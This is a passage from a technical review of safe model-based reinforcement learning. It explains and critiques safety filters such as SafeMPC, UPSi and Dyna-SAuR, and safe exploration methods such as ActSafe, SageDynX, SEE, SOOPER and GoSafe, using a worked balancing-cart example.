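The costs are averaged over successful runs only, so they exclude the first controller's many crashes. With a 15-step performance plan, SafeMPC had only a slightly higher cost and never failed. Without a performance plan, it found no reasonable strategy.

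These results don't test the theorem directly. Koller and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative, and they designed the backup controller from the system's true equations, which a real learner would not have. Some of the difference also came from the fallback. With 15-step plans, the controller without a safety plan apparently crashed because its solver found no solution and it had no other action to apply. Even if the 48 episodes were independent, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent.

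### Noise and lack of data

A Gaussian process compares every new point with every measured one, so predictions become slow as data accumulate. Koller and colleagues kept at most 150 measurements. Neural networks can learn from far more data, but a single network's prediction doesn't indicate whether the input is unlike the training data.

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Each network predicts an average next state and a variance around it. Together they can distinguish two sources of uncertainty. The predicted variance represents noise, such as the cart's draught, which more data will not reduce. Disagreement between the networks' averages indicates a lack of data, as with the pull of the stiff hinge before anyone has measured it.

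A planner that ignores disagreement is prone to model exploitation. The optimiser searches for any plan that the model predicts will satisfy the constraints, so it tends to find places where the model is too optimistic.

Suppose the cart's model is learned from data with inputs no larger than 0.1 in size, and it wrongly predicts that full braking reduces the lean by 0.3 instead of 0.2. If the learner proposes u = 0 at x = 0.4, the worst next state is 0.58. The model predicts that full braking would then bring the cart back to 0.496, inside the safe set, so the filter approves the input. In reality, full braking leaves the cart at 0.596 in the worst draught, and recovery from there isn't guaranteed.

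A safety filter is especially vulnerable to this error. It changes the proposed action as little as possible, so its plan often relies on a drastic recovery later. Data collected during cautious operation are least likely to contain such manoeuvres.

### One tube for each network

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) presents an early filter based on an ensemble. The filter uses five networks and predicts a separate tube with each. It accepts an input only if a single plan keeps all five tubes within the constraints and brings them all into the terminal set. Adding networks therefore makes the filter safer but also more restrictive.

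The method can start with only data from a safe but unskilled controller. Gronauer and colleagues used 8,000 measurements per task, which a machine sampling 50 times a second could collect in under three minutes.

Gronauer and colleagues base their safety argument on the assumption that, at every predicted step, the true state lies in one of the ensemble's tubes or between them. If the constraints are convex, states between safe tubes are also safe, and the usual induction with a stored plan applies. They present the argument as an intuition supported by experiments and acknowledge that the assumption is very strong, since a network is accurate only where it has data.

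The tubes may also be too small. As printed, the formula uses the predicted noise covariance as the shape of the ellipsoid, without enlarging it. Even if the covariance were exactly right and the noise normally distributed, the ellipsoid after one step would contain only 39 percent of outcomes for a system with two state variables and 9 percent for one with four.

The filter led to fewer violations than most of the safe reinforcement learning methods it was compared with in simulations of a pendulum, a cart and pole, a two-jointed arm and a drone, with five training runs each. One method did about as well on the drone. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20 percent, cut violations by roughly another factor of ten, leaving none on the pendulum and almost none on the drone. Knowledge of physics helps because it still applies where the networks have no data.

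In most cases, the filter failed to find a plan at 0 to 2 percent of steps, but in the worst case on the arm it failed at about 39 percent. It was also limited to small networks, with at most 20 neurons per hidden layer, because the solver has to evaluate all of them repeatedly.

### Requiring the model to be certain

Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute many of the earlier filter's failures to model exploitation. Their Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter, or UPSi, allows only plans that stay where the networks agree. For each state variable, it calculates

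G = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

G is 1 when the networks agree perfectly and close to 0 when they disagree widely. The filter averages G over all the state variables and rejects the plan if the average is below a threshold ξ. In the cart example, no network has data on full braking, so their predictions would probably differ and the filter would reject the plan.

With a single state variable and ξ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the disagreement can be at most a third of the noise's standard deviation. Because the measure is relative to the noise, a disagreement that passes in a noisy system can fail in a quiet one. Averaging can also hide a large disagreement about one variable. If a drone's networks agreed perfectly on eleven state variables and disagreed completely on the twelfth, the average would be 0.917, which passes a threshold of 0.9.

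UPSi then surrounds the planned trajectory with a single tube. Its main theorem states that the tube contains every state the system could reach. At each step, the proof encloses the sum of three parts in an ellipsoid: the old deviation moved by a linear approximation, the new noise, and the error of the approximation. If the tube's largest half-width is r and there is no feedback, the error of the approximation is at most

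½ ar² + b√ε · r

The constant a limits how quickly the slope of the dynamics changes, b limits how quickly the size of the noise changes with the state, and ε sets the largest possible noise. For the cart, a is zero because the dynamics are linear, and b is zero because the draught's limit is the same everywhere.

The theorem assumes that, wherever the networks are certain enough, their average prediction is exactly right and their noise estimate is never too small. It therefore doesn't establish whether agreement between networks is a reliable sign of accuracy, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. SafeMPC's tube allows for the remaining error of the learned model, but UPSi's doesn't. An unnoticed error of 0.02 in the cart's model would be as dangerous as underestimating the draught by 0.02.

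A second theorem proves recursive feasibility, which means that if the filter has a plan at the first step, it will have one at every later step. The theorem also assumes that the terminal controller keeps the tube inside the terminal set, and that a tube calculated at the next step is never larger than the corresponding part of the old one.

In a test of the first theorem, all 100,000 simulated runs of the cart and pole stayed inside the predicted tube. The conditions were favourable, because Frauenknecht and colleagues supplied the correct constants, trained the networks on 30,000 runs and started every trajectory from the same state. The result supports the tube calculation for an accurate model, but it doesn't show whether a poorly trained ensemble would detect its own errors.

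### The version of UPSi used for learning

For the learning experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues dropped the feedback and several parts that the theorem depends on. They left out the linear approximation error and required certainty only for the planned state and input, not for the whole tube around them.

They also combined the noise from different steps as if it were independent. For the cart without feedback, this gives a half-width after two steps of √(0.12² + 0.1²) = 0.156. The correct value is 0.22, because two draughts can push in the same direction. For the drone, they scaled the tube to contain only 40 percent of the predicted noise.

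When the filter cannot find a new plan, it continues with the stored one. Once that plan runs out, it applies the learner's input unchecked, because the terminal set grows during training and the terminal controller may not work everywhere in it. The formal guarantee no longer holds, so the results below are only measurements.

Each method was trained eight times on a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a drone that had to keep its roll and pitch within 10 degrees. UPSi earned about as much reward as learners without a filter and led to substantially fewer violations than the filter of Gronauer and colleagues. The improvement was clearer on the last two systems, which offer more ways to exploit errors in the model.

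| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps without a plan, Gronauer and colleagues | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Training steps without a plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Inputs changed in evaluation, Gronauer and colleagues | 0 to 50% | 0 to 80% | 0 to 39% |
| Inputs changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11 to 52% | 46 to 96% | 81 to 100% |
| Predicted noise covered by UPSi's tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |

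UPSi found plans more often even though it had an extra constraint. It also intervened more, changing at least 81 percent of the drone's inputs in evaluation. Many of these changes may have been tiny, since any difference from the proposed input counts as an intervention.

### When no input can pass

A model can be so uncertain that no input passes the check. Suppose the cart's designer knows only that the motor's effect b is at least 0.5. If b is 0.5, full braking reduces the lean by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which only cancels the worst draught and leaves nothing to stop the lean from growing. The check therefore can't certify any input in any state, even though every state up to 0.5 is safe with the true value b = 1.

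SafeMPC avoids this situation by assuming a backup controller that works from the start. Without one, the controller has to act before it can prove that any action is safe. Capone and colleagues (2025) propose gathering the missing data during operation. When no input satisfies the safety condition, their controller treats the choice of input as a bandit problem, in which a learner has to try uncertain options to find a good one, and collects measurements until the condition has a solution again. This keeps the system safe only if the controller collects enough data to restore a solution before a violation occurs.

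For the cart, a single measurement can be enough. Suppose the controller applies u = 0.2 at x = 0 and the draught adds 0.06, so the next state is 0.26. Since the draught is at most 0.1, the motor must have contributed at least 0.16, so b is at least 0.8. With b at least 0.8, the cart can stay safe from any lean up to 0.3, which includes its present lean of 0.26.

If the draught had been −0.06 instead, the next state would have been 0.14. The motor's contribution could then have been as small as 0.04, so the measurement would not have raised the lower limit on b. The controller can't safely make many pushes that fail to raise this limit. Two pushes of 0.2 in the same direction, with the worst draught, would take the cart from upright to 0.66, where recovery isn't guaranteed. This approach suits systems that take many measurements before they can drift far.

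### Learning the filter itself

Solving a planning problem at every step becomes slow with many states and large networks. An alternative is to train the filter in advance. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes Dyna-SAuR, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train both the filter and the policy that performs the task. The designer supplies a definition of failure and some initial data.

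The filter practises only inside a learned model, where crashes cost nothing. It earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the system is safe and the model is certain. If either condition fails, it receives a large penalty and the run ends. With a discount factor γ, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), and the total for a run that lasts T steps is

(1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The filter's estimate of this total can therefore be converted into an expected time to failure. With γ = 0.99, for example, a total of zero corresponds to about 69 steps.

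In each state, the trained filter draws one flat boundary through the range of possible inputs and allows only those on one side. If the policy's proposal is on the wrong side, the filter moves it to the nearest allowed input. The filter's output is a vector u whose direction selects the allowed side and whose length sets how strict the boundary is. With inputs scaled to run from −1 to 1, an input a is allowed if

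w · a ≥ (2‖u‖ − 1)‖w‖₁, where w = u/‖u‖

and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's components. At x = 0.4, the cart's highest safe input of −0.08 is −0.4 on this scale, so the ideal filter would output −0.7. Training also penalises long vectors, which discourages the filter from blocking more inputs than necessary.

After each round of training, the policy collects new data from the real environment with the filter on. This data reduces the model's uncertainty about more states, so the next filter can allow more actions. Many simulated training runs start from states that led to earlier failures or from states in successful runs, where an overcautious filter would do the most harm.

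Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart and pole with four states and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 states and six inputs, using ten training runs for each. It had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the other methods, and at most one per training run on the cart and pole. On the walker, it earned about as much reward as a standard safe learning method but less than an unfiltered learner, and its performance stopped improving early. Eisele and colleagues consider it a limitation that the certain region grows slowly in systems with many states.

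The theorem in the main text shows that each output vector corresponds to exactly one boundary and that the boundary always crosses the range of possible inputs. It does not establish that the filter makes the right choice, so the evidence for safety is experimental. Before using a filter, Dyna-SAuR tests it in the same model used to train it. If the model assigns high confidence to wrong predictions, the filter can pass the test and still fail on the real system.

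*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (October 2026) trains a network, the safety critic, to predict whether a walking robot will get through the next H steps without a failure such as a fall. The method does not use an explicit model of the dynamics. The training data are recorded runs, and each state is labeled safe if no failure followed within H steps.

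Such labels can miss slow failures. A cart at 0.52 takes 18 steps to violate its constraint under full braking and the worst draught, so with H = 10 every such run would label that state safe. Longer horizons catch more of these cases, but the paper reports that they make the critic harder to train and can make it too cautious.

The method trains several critics and gives most weight to the most pessimistic predictions. During training, it also penalises critics whose safety score drops from one safe state to the next faster than a control barrier function allows. Because this is only a penalty, the trained critic can still violate the limit. When the policy proposes an input that would lower the score too much, the method corrects the input with a simple formula instead of solving a planning problem.

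In simulations of a four-legged robot, the filter reduced falls caused by noisy motors, pushes and rough ground, while rewards remained competitive with those of unfiltered learners. The critic must be trained on failures to predict them, and the training method keeps a separate store of unsafe examples to prevent forgetting. Collecting failures is practical in a simulator, but a robot learning from scratch on real hardware would have to fall many times before the critic could protect it.

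## Enlarging the safe set through exploration

Exploration can enlarge the region in which further exploration is safe. A controller with an inaccurate model can certify only a few inputs as safe, but applying them produces new measurements, which can lower the model's error bound and so let the controller certify more inputs.

For the cart, let b be a bound on everything the model fails to predict, including both the draught and the model's own error. With b = 0.1, the safe limit was 0.5. For other values of b, the same calculation gives a limit of

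(0.2 − b)/0.2

| Bound b | Safe states | Safe inputs at x = 0 | Safe inputs at x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.1 to 0.1 | none |
| 0.10 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to −0.08 |
| 0.05 | −0.75 to 0.75 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

By the formula, the set shrinks to a single point at b = 0.2, where the worst disturbance cancels full braking. But the set is already empty once b exceeds 1/6, because the cart cannot stay inside an interval narrower than the spread the disturbance causes in one step.

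Learning can lower b only to the size of the draught. If the draught reaches 0.1 and the model's error initially adds 0.05, accurate data can widen the safe interval from 0.25 to at most 0.5 on either side.

### From data inside the set to states outside it

A model's error usually varies with the state, and a safe learner can measure it only inside the current safe set. Suppose again that the air is calm but a stiff hinge adds an unknown amount to the next state. The designer knows this amount is at most 0.15 in size and changes by at most 0.3 per unit of lean. Before any measurement, the safe limit is 0.25.

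The controller then measures the hinge's effect throughout this interval and finds that it is zero. At a lean x beyond 0.25, the effect can now be at most 0.3(x − 0.25). The new safe limit c satisfies

1.2c − 0.2 + 0.3(c − 0.25) = c

which gives c = 0.55. Measuring up to 0.55 extends the limit to 0.73, and the next two rounds extend it to 0.84 and 0.90. Each round closes 40 percent of the remaining distance to 1, the true limit in calm air.

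Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that once a safe set is the largest the current model allows, it cannot grow without a continuity assumption of this kind.

A safe set can also grow without a better model if the controller hasn't yet certified every state the model allows. Frauenknecht and colleagues enlarge their filter's terminal set after each episode by adding states from which the filter found a safe plan. With a terminal set from −0.2 to 0.2 and ten-step plans, the cart's filter can certify states up to 0.45. Using that larger interval as the next terminal set extends the limit to 0.49. With b = 0.1, growth of this kind cannot raise the limit above 0.5.

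### Pessimistic and optimistic sets

A learner's data usually fit many different models. The pessimistic safe set contains the states from which a single policy is safe under all of these models. The policy must be the same for every model because the controller does not know which one is true. The optimistic safe set contains the states that are safe under at least one of the models. If the true system is among these models, its safe set lies between the two.

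Suppose the cart's data are consistent with any b from 0.05 to 0.15, and the true value is 0.1. The pessimistic set then extends to 0.25, the optimistic set to 0.75 and the true set to 0.5. If more data narrow b to between 0.08 and 0.12, the pessimistic set grows to 0.4 and the optimistic set shrinks to 0.6.

The controller stays inside the pessimistic set and uses the optimistic set to decide which leans are worth investigating. If the task's reward is highest at a lean of 0.1, the controller can already go there and has no reason to learn about larger leans. If the reward is highest at 0.6, the controller has reason to take more measurements because 0.6 might be safe, although it will turn out not to be. If the reward is highest at 0.9, the controller can rule out that lean without more measurements because no plausible model makes it safe.

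*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) includes a state in the pessimistic set only if the state meets the constraint and the learner can enter it from the current safe set and leave it again. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies similar tests of safe arrival and safe return to systems that move partly at random.

### Growing a region of attraction

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) certify states with a Lyapunov function, a formula v(x) that is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. If a policy lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most c, the system stays among those states, called a region of attraction, and settles at the target. For the cart in calm air, v = |x| works with the policy u = −0.4x, which multiplies the lean by 0.8 at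 each step.

The true next state is uncertain, so the algorithm uses an upper confidence limit on v at the next state, based on a Gaussian process. It checks this limit on a grid and adds a margin for the states between grid points. Each round then has three steps:

1. Find the policy with the largest region that passes the check.
2. Within this region, choose the state and input whose effect on v is most uncertain.
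3. Drive the system to that state, apply the input and update the model.

The policy's inputs must lower v, but an exploratory input only has to keep the next state inside the certified region, since the policy can bring the system back from there. If the cart's region extends to 0.5 in calm air, the controller may apply u = 0.2 at x = 0.2. This raises the lean to 0.44, which is still inside the region.

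Berkenkamp and colleagues compare an idealised version of the algorithm with an oracle that starts from the same safe set and knows, to within ε, how inputs inside its safe set affect v. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never leaves the true region of attraction and, after a finite number of measurements, certifies at least as much of that region as the oracle does. The number of measurements grows with the number of grid points in the safe set and with 1/ε². The proof assumes a given Lyapunov function, a safe initial policy, a bound on the complexity of the model error, and the ability to reach any chosen state in the region.

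In a simulation, the algorithm trained a neural network to balance a pendulum, starting from a model that underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than at the start and still lay within the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. This practical version gives up the guarantee of full exploration. It also uses narrower confidence limits than the theorem requires, so they hold with high probability at each state separately but not at every state simultaneously.

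### Expanding a set of policies

A grid of states soon becomes too large to store. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) avoids the grid by defining safety for whole policies. A policy belongs to the pessimistic set if its expected total cost over an episode stays within a budget under every plausible model. Because the budget limits only the expected cost, individual episodes can still exceed it.

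ActSafe first explores without using the task's reward. In each episode, it runs the pessimistically safe policy that has the most model uncertainty along its predicted trajectory. The new data reduce this uncertainty, which brings more policies into the safe set. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward within the enlarged set.

A learner that pursued reward from the beginning could get stuck at a smaller reward than it could safely reach. Suppose the cart starts with b = 0.15, so only leans up to 0.25 are certified, and the reward has a small peak at a lean of 0.1 and a larger one at 0.4. The learner would settle near 0.1 and might never collect the data needed to certify 0.4.

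As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode stays within the budget, and that after n* episodes the learner can find a policy within ε of the best one reachable in H rounds of expansion. They assume a safe initial policy, normally distributed noise, and limits on the complexity of the dynamics and on how quickly the dynamics and costs change. Their bound on n* involves the sixth power of the episode length T:

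n*/(γβ⁴) ≥ constant × (H + 1)T⁶/ε²

Here γ measures how much information the data could provide and β scales the confidence limits. Doubling the episode length multiplies the right-hand side by 64, so the bound is useful mainly as proof that exploration ends.

ActSafe, using Gaussian processes, incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration on a simulated pendulum and a cart and pole. A version that ignored model uncertainty incurred some but ended with a higher reward. As and colleagues used neural networks for tasks controlled from camera images, and allowed 200,000 steps of data collection, less than 5 percent of the total, before requiring safety. ActSafe then had far fewer violations than the other methods. These image-based tests measure safety after a warm-up, but a robot without a safe place to practise could not begin this way.

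### Exploring without resets

ActSafe returns the system to a starting state after each episode, but a controller for a drone in flight or a running chemical plant has to learn from one continuous run. It also can't steer the system exactly to an informative state, because it is still learning the dynamics that accurate steering requires.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler et al., 2025) solves this by placing two requirements on each plan. To keep the system safe, the plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set under every plausible model. To ensure that the controller learns something, at least one plausible model must predict that the plan will pass through a state and input where the dynamics are very uncertain. The real system then either follows that prediction closely and reaches the informative state, or departs from it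 and reveals an error in that model.

The main theorem has four assumptions:

1. The dynamics belong to the class of functions that a chosen kernel can generate, with a known bound on their complexity.
2. The dynamics, the policies and the model's uncertainty change at limited rates as the state changes.
3. The system starts in a known safe set, where a known policy keeps it under every plausible model. Within this set, a controller can also steer between any two states in a limited number of steps.
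4. The product βγ grows more slowly than the number of model updates.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraints then hold at every step and exploration ends after at most n* rounds. At the end, the controller can certify essentially every policy that is safe for the true system by a margin ε, as long as a continuous path of such policies connects it to one already certified. If each plan has H_c steps, σ describes the noise and ε_c is the smallest uncertainty that counts as informative, n* is the largest integer that satisfies

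n*/(βγ) ≤ C/ε_c², with C = 8H_c/log(1 + H_c/σ²)

The total exploration time is at most n*H_c steps. If βγ barely changed, halving ε_c would quadruple this limit. Prajapat and colleagues also prove that, for two common kernels, any algorithm with this kind of guarantee needs a number of measurements that grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

The margin ε cannot be arbitrarily small when there are disturbances, because they can push the system away from the informative state. To be sure of finding an uncertainty of ε_c, the controller has to aim for a larger one:

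ε_d = ε_c + L_w S(ε_c + η)

Here η is the largest disturbance, L_w bounds how quickly the uncertainty changes with the state, and L bounds how much a deviation can grow in one step. S is the sum of the powers of L + L_w over the steps of the plan.

For the cart with feedback of −0.4, L is 0.8 and η is 0.1. If L_w is 0.1 and plans have ten steps, an ε_c of 0.01 requires an ε_d of about 0.08. In calm air, 0.017 would be enough. Without feedback, L is 1.2 and ε_d rises to 0.48, so exploration could end while the model is still very inaccurate.

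### Learning only what the task needs

Prajapat and colleagues' second algorithm, SageDynX, chooses what to learn based on the task. It calculates the highest reward possible under any plausible model and the reward it can already guarantee with a safe policy. It explores until the two are close enough, collecting informative data, preferably near the most promising trajectory, and replanning from the system's current state. It always keeps a safe route back to the known safe set but rarely has to take it.

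A second theorem guarantees that SageDynX satisfies the constraints at all times, stops within the same n* rounds and finds a policy within Kε of the best connected one, for some constant K above 10. The theorem requires a dynamics model that is accurate inside the known safe set from the start, and it covers rewards only over a finite horizon.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation on a six-state drone tracing a heart shape and a four-state car following a track. They compared it with a controller that never learned and one that explored before pursuing the task. SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much regret, measured against a controller that knew the true dynamics. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control.

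The experimenters had the second controller explore for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car. A shorter exploration phase might have reduced its regret, so the factor of ten partly reflects their choice of exploration length.

### When the set stops growing

Yang and colleagues ask where the loop between data and safe inputs must end. They call a set of safe state-input pairs a feasible zone, and their uncertain model gives every possible next state for each pair. The loop reaches an equilibrium when the zone is the largest the model allows and data from inside the zone can't rule out any more of the model's predictions.

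Yang and colleagues' algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and pruning the model. Inside the zone, it keeps only the observed next state for each state-input pair. Outside the zone, it removes predictions that no sufficiently smooth function consistent with the data could produce. Yang and colleagues prove that the model never becomes less certain and the zone never shrinks, and that if neither changes in a round, the model and zone are at the equilibrium. With finitely many states and inputs, this happens after finitely many rounds.

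The theory assumes that the system has no random disturbances and that experimenters can start it from any state. Exact pruning requires solving an NP-hard problem, which has no known efficient general method, so the practical version removes only the predictions that a simpler test can exclude. This version had no constraint violations in three simulations.

| System | Rounds | Share of the true safe zone found |
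|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a mass that the input accelerates) | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

The pendulum's result could reflect the true equilibrium or the approximate pruning, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

Small changes in the assumptions could greatly reduce how much of the zone SEE found. The double integrator's next state changes by at most 1.73 times the change in state and input. When the designer overestimated this constant as 1.90, SEE still found the whole zone, but at 2.00 it found only about 1 percent. Halving the radius of the region where the initial model was exact cut the share found from 100 to 0.4 percent.

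The cart with the stiff hinge shows how a cautious estimate of the smoothness constant can stop exploration early on a grid. If the cart's safe limit can grow only in whole steps of 0.04, it reaches about 0.9 with a constant of 0.3. With a constant of 2, the limit grows less each round and stops at about 0.56. An estimate below the true constant would be worse, because it could certify unsafe inputs as safe.

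### Falling back on a cautious policy

A designer may already have a safe but mediocre policy, for example from a simulator or recorded data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy both as a backup and as a starting point for learning. Its method, SOOPER, limits the expected total cost per episode, as ActSafe does.

Before applying each input, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it applied that input and then switched to the cautious policy. It adds this estimate to the cost so far in the episode, and if the total exceeds the budget, it uses the cautious policy instead. For example, if the budget is 1, the cost so far is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.7, the total is 1.1, so SOOPER uses the cautious policy.

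The learner trains in a model where an episode ends whenever this switch would occur. It then receives only the reward that the cautious policy could guarantee from that state, so training favours safe behaviour that earns more. A bonus for visiting uncertain states rewards exploration that enlarges the set of policies the learner can use safely.

Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode meets the cost limit with high probability if the cautious policy is safe under all the initially plausible models and the usual smoothness assumptions hold. They also bound the total regret over N episodes, which is the reward lost relative to the best safe policy. The bound grows as √N times a factor that depends on the information available in the data. If that factor stayed constant, the bound on average regret per episode would be ten times smaller after 10,000 episodes than after 100.

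SOOPER stayed within its cost limits in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. It did at least as well as every other method that stayed within the limits. Across five repetitions on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward over training and met the cost limit throughout.

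SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty because finding the worst plausible model is usually intractable. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw a finite number of models at random and require the policy to meet the cost limit under all of them. This works if at least one sample is close enough to the true system, but ensuring that can take many samples. With a complexity bound of 2 and a 99 percent chance of success, their formula requires at least 32 samples for one state variable and about 13,700 for four, before accounting for how close the sample must be. They report that far fewer were enough in practice.

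### Regions that stay out of reach

Suppose a cushion beside the balancing cart supports the pole from a lean of 0.5 and would hold it steady at any larger lean, so that every lean up to 1 is safe. Without the cushion, a lean above 0.5 can lead to a violation. Measurements below 0.5 are the same in both cases, so if the designer's smoothness assumption allows for both, a controller that must be safe in both can never let the pole lean far enough to test for the cushion.

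This argument applies to every method with such a guarantee, however much data it collects. It is why the theorem of Prajapat and colleagues covers only policies connected to those already certified. Yang and colleagues note that a feasible zone can consist of separate parts, and that exploring another part would require restarting the system there. A designer could also supply information from outside the experiment, such as a drawing that shows the cushion.

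Some apparent gaps can be crossed. In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) consider methods that search over a policy's parameters, such as the gains of a robot's controller. Two groups of safe parameter values may have unsafe values between them. A method that changes the parameters only in certified steps cannot move between the groups, even if both keep the robot in the same region of states.

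GoSafe first learns which backup policies work from which states. It can then try a distant parameter value from a safe starting state and switch to a backup if the robot approaches the edge of the region where a backup is known to work. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, GoSafe finds the best safe policy overall with high probability, and demonstrate it on a real rotating pendulum. But if a policy can succeed only by passing through states from which no known backup can recover, GoSafe interrupts the trial before the policy can succeed.

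### Whether to learn the dynamics everywhere

Learning the dynamics everywhere before pursuing any reward is usually wasteful for a single task. Wendl and colleagues object that it collects data on behaviour unrelated to the task and permits arbitrarily poor performance until the exploration phase ends. The SageDynX results support this objection, though only in two simulations.

Pursuing reward alone also causes a problem, because the learner can get stuck at a local optimum. In ActSafe's experiments on tasks with rare rewards, a learner that pursued only reward did much worse than one that explored first. Task-directed exploration avoids both problems if the learner also considers rewards in states that might be safe but that it has not yet certified.

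The methods differ in how they balance reward against information. SOOPER adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward, with a bonus weight that the designer has to choose. Vignola and colleagues instead require each trajectory to provide a minimum amount of information. The learner uses the policy with the highest expected reward if it meets this requirement, and otherwise has to choose a more informative one.

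Task-directed exploration with SageDynX has the same worst-case limit of n* rounds as the algorithm that learns everything, because a difficult task may depend on the dynamics everywhere. Learning more widely also makes sense for a robot that will later receive many different tasks, since it can reuse the model.

A model that is accurate over more of the state space can also help with safety. If a controller has learned the dynamics only along its usual path, its error bounds remain large elsewhere. A strong gust could then push the system into a state from which recovery is possible, but where the controller cannot certify any input as safe.
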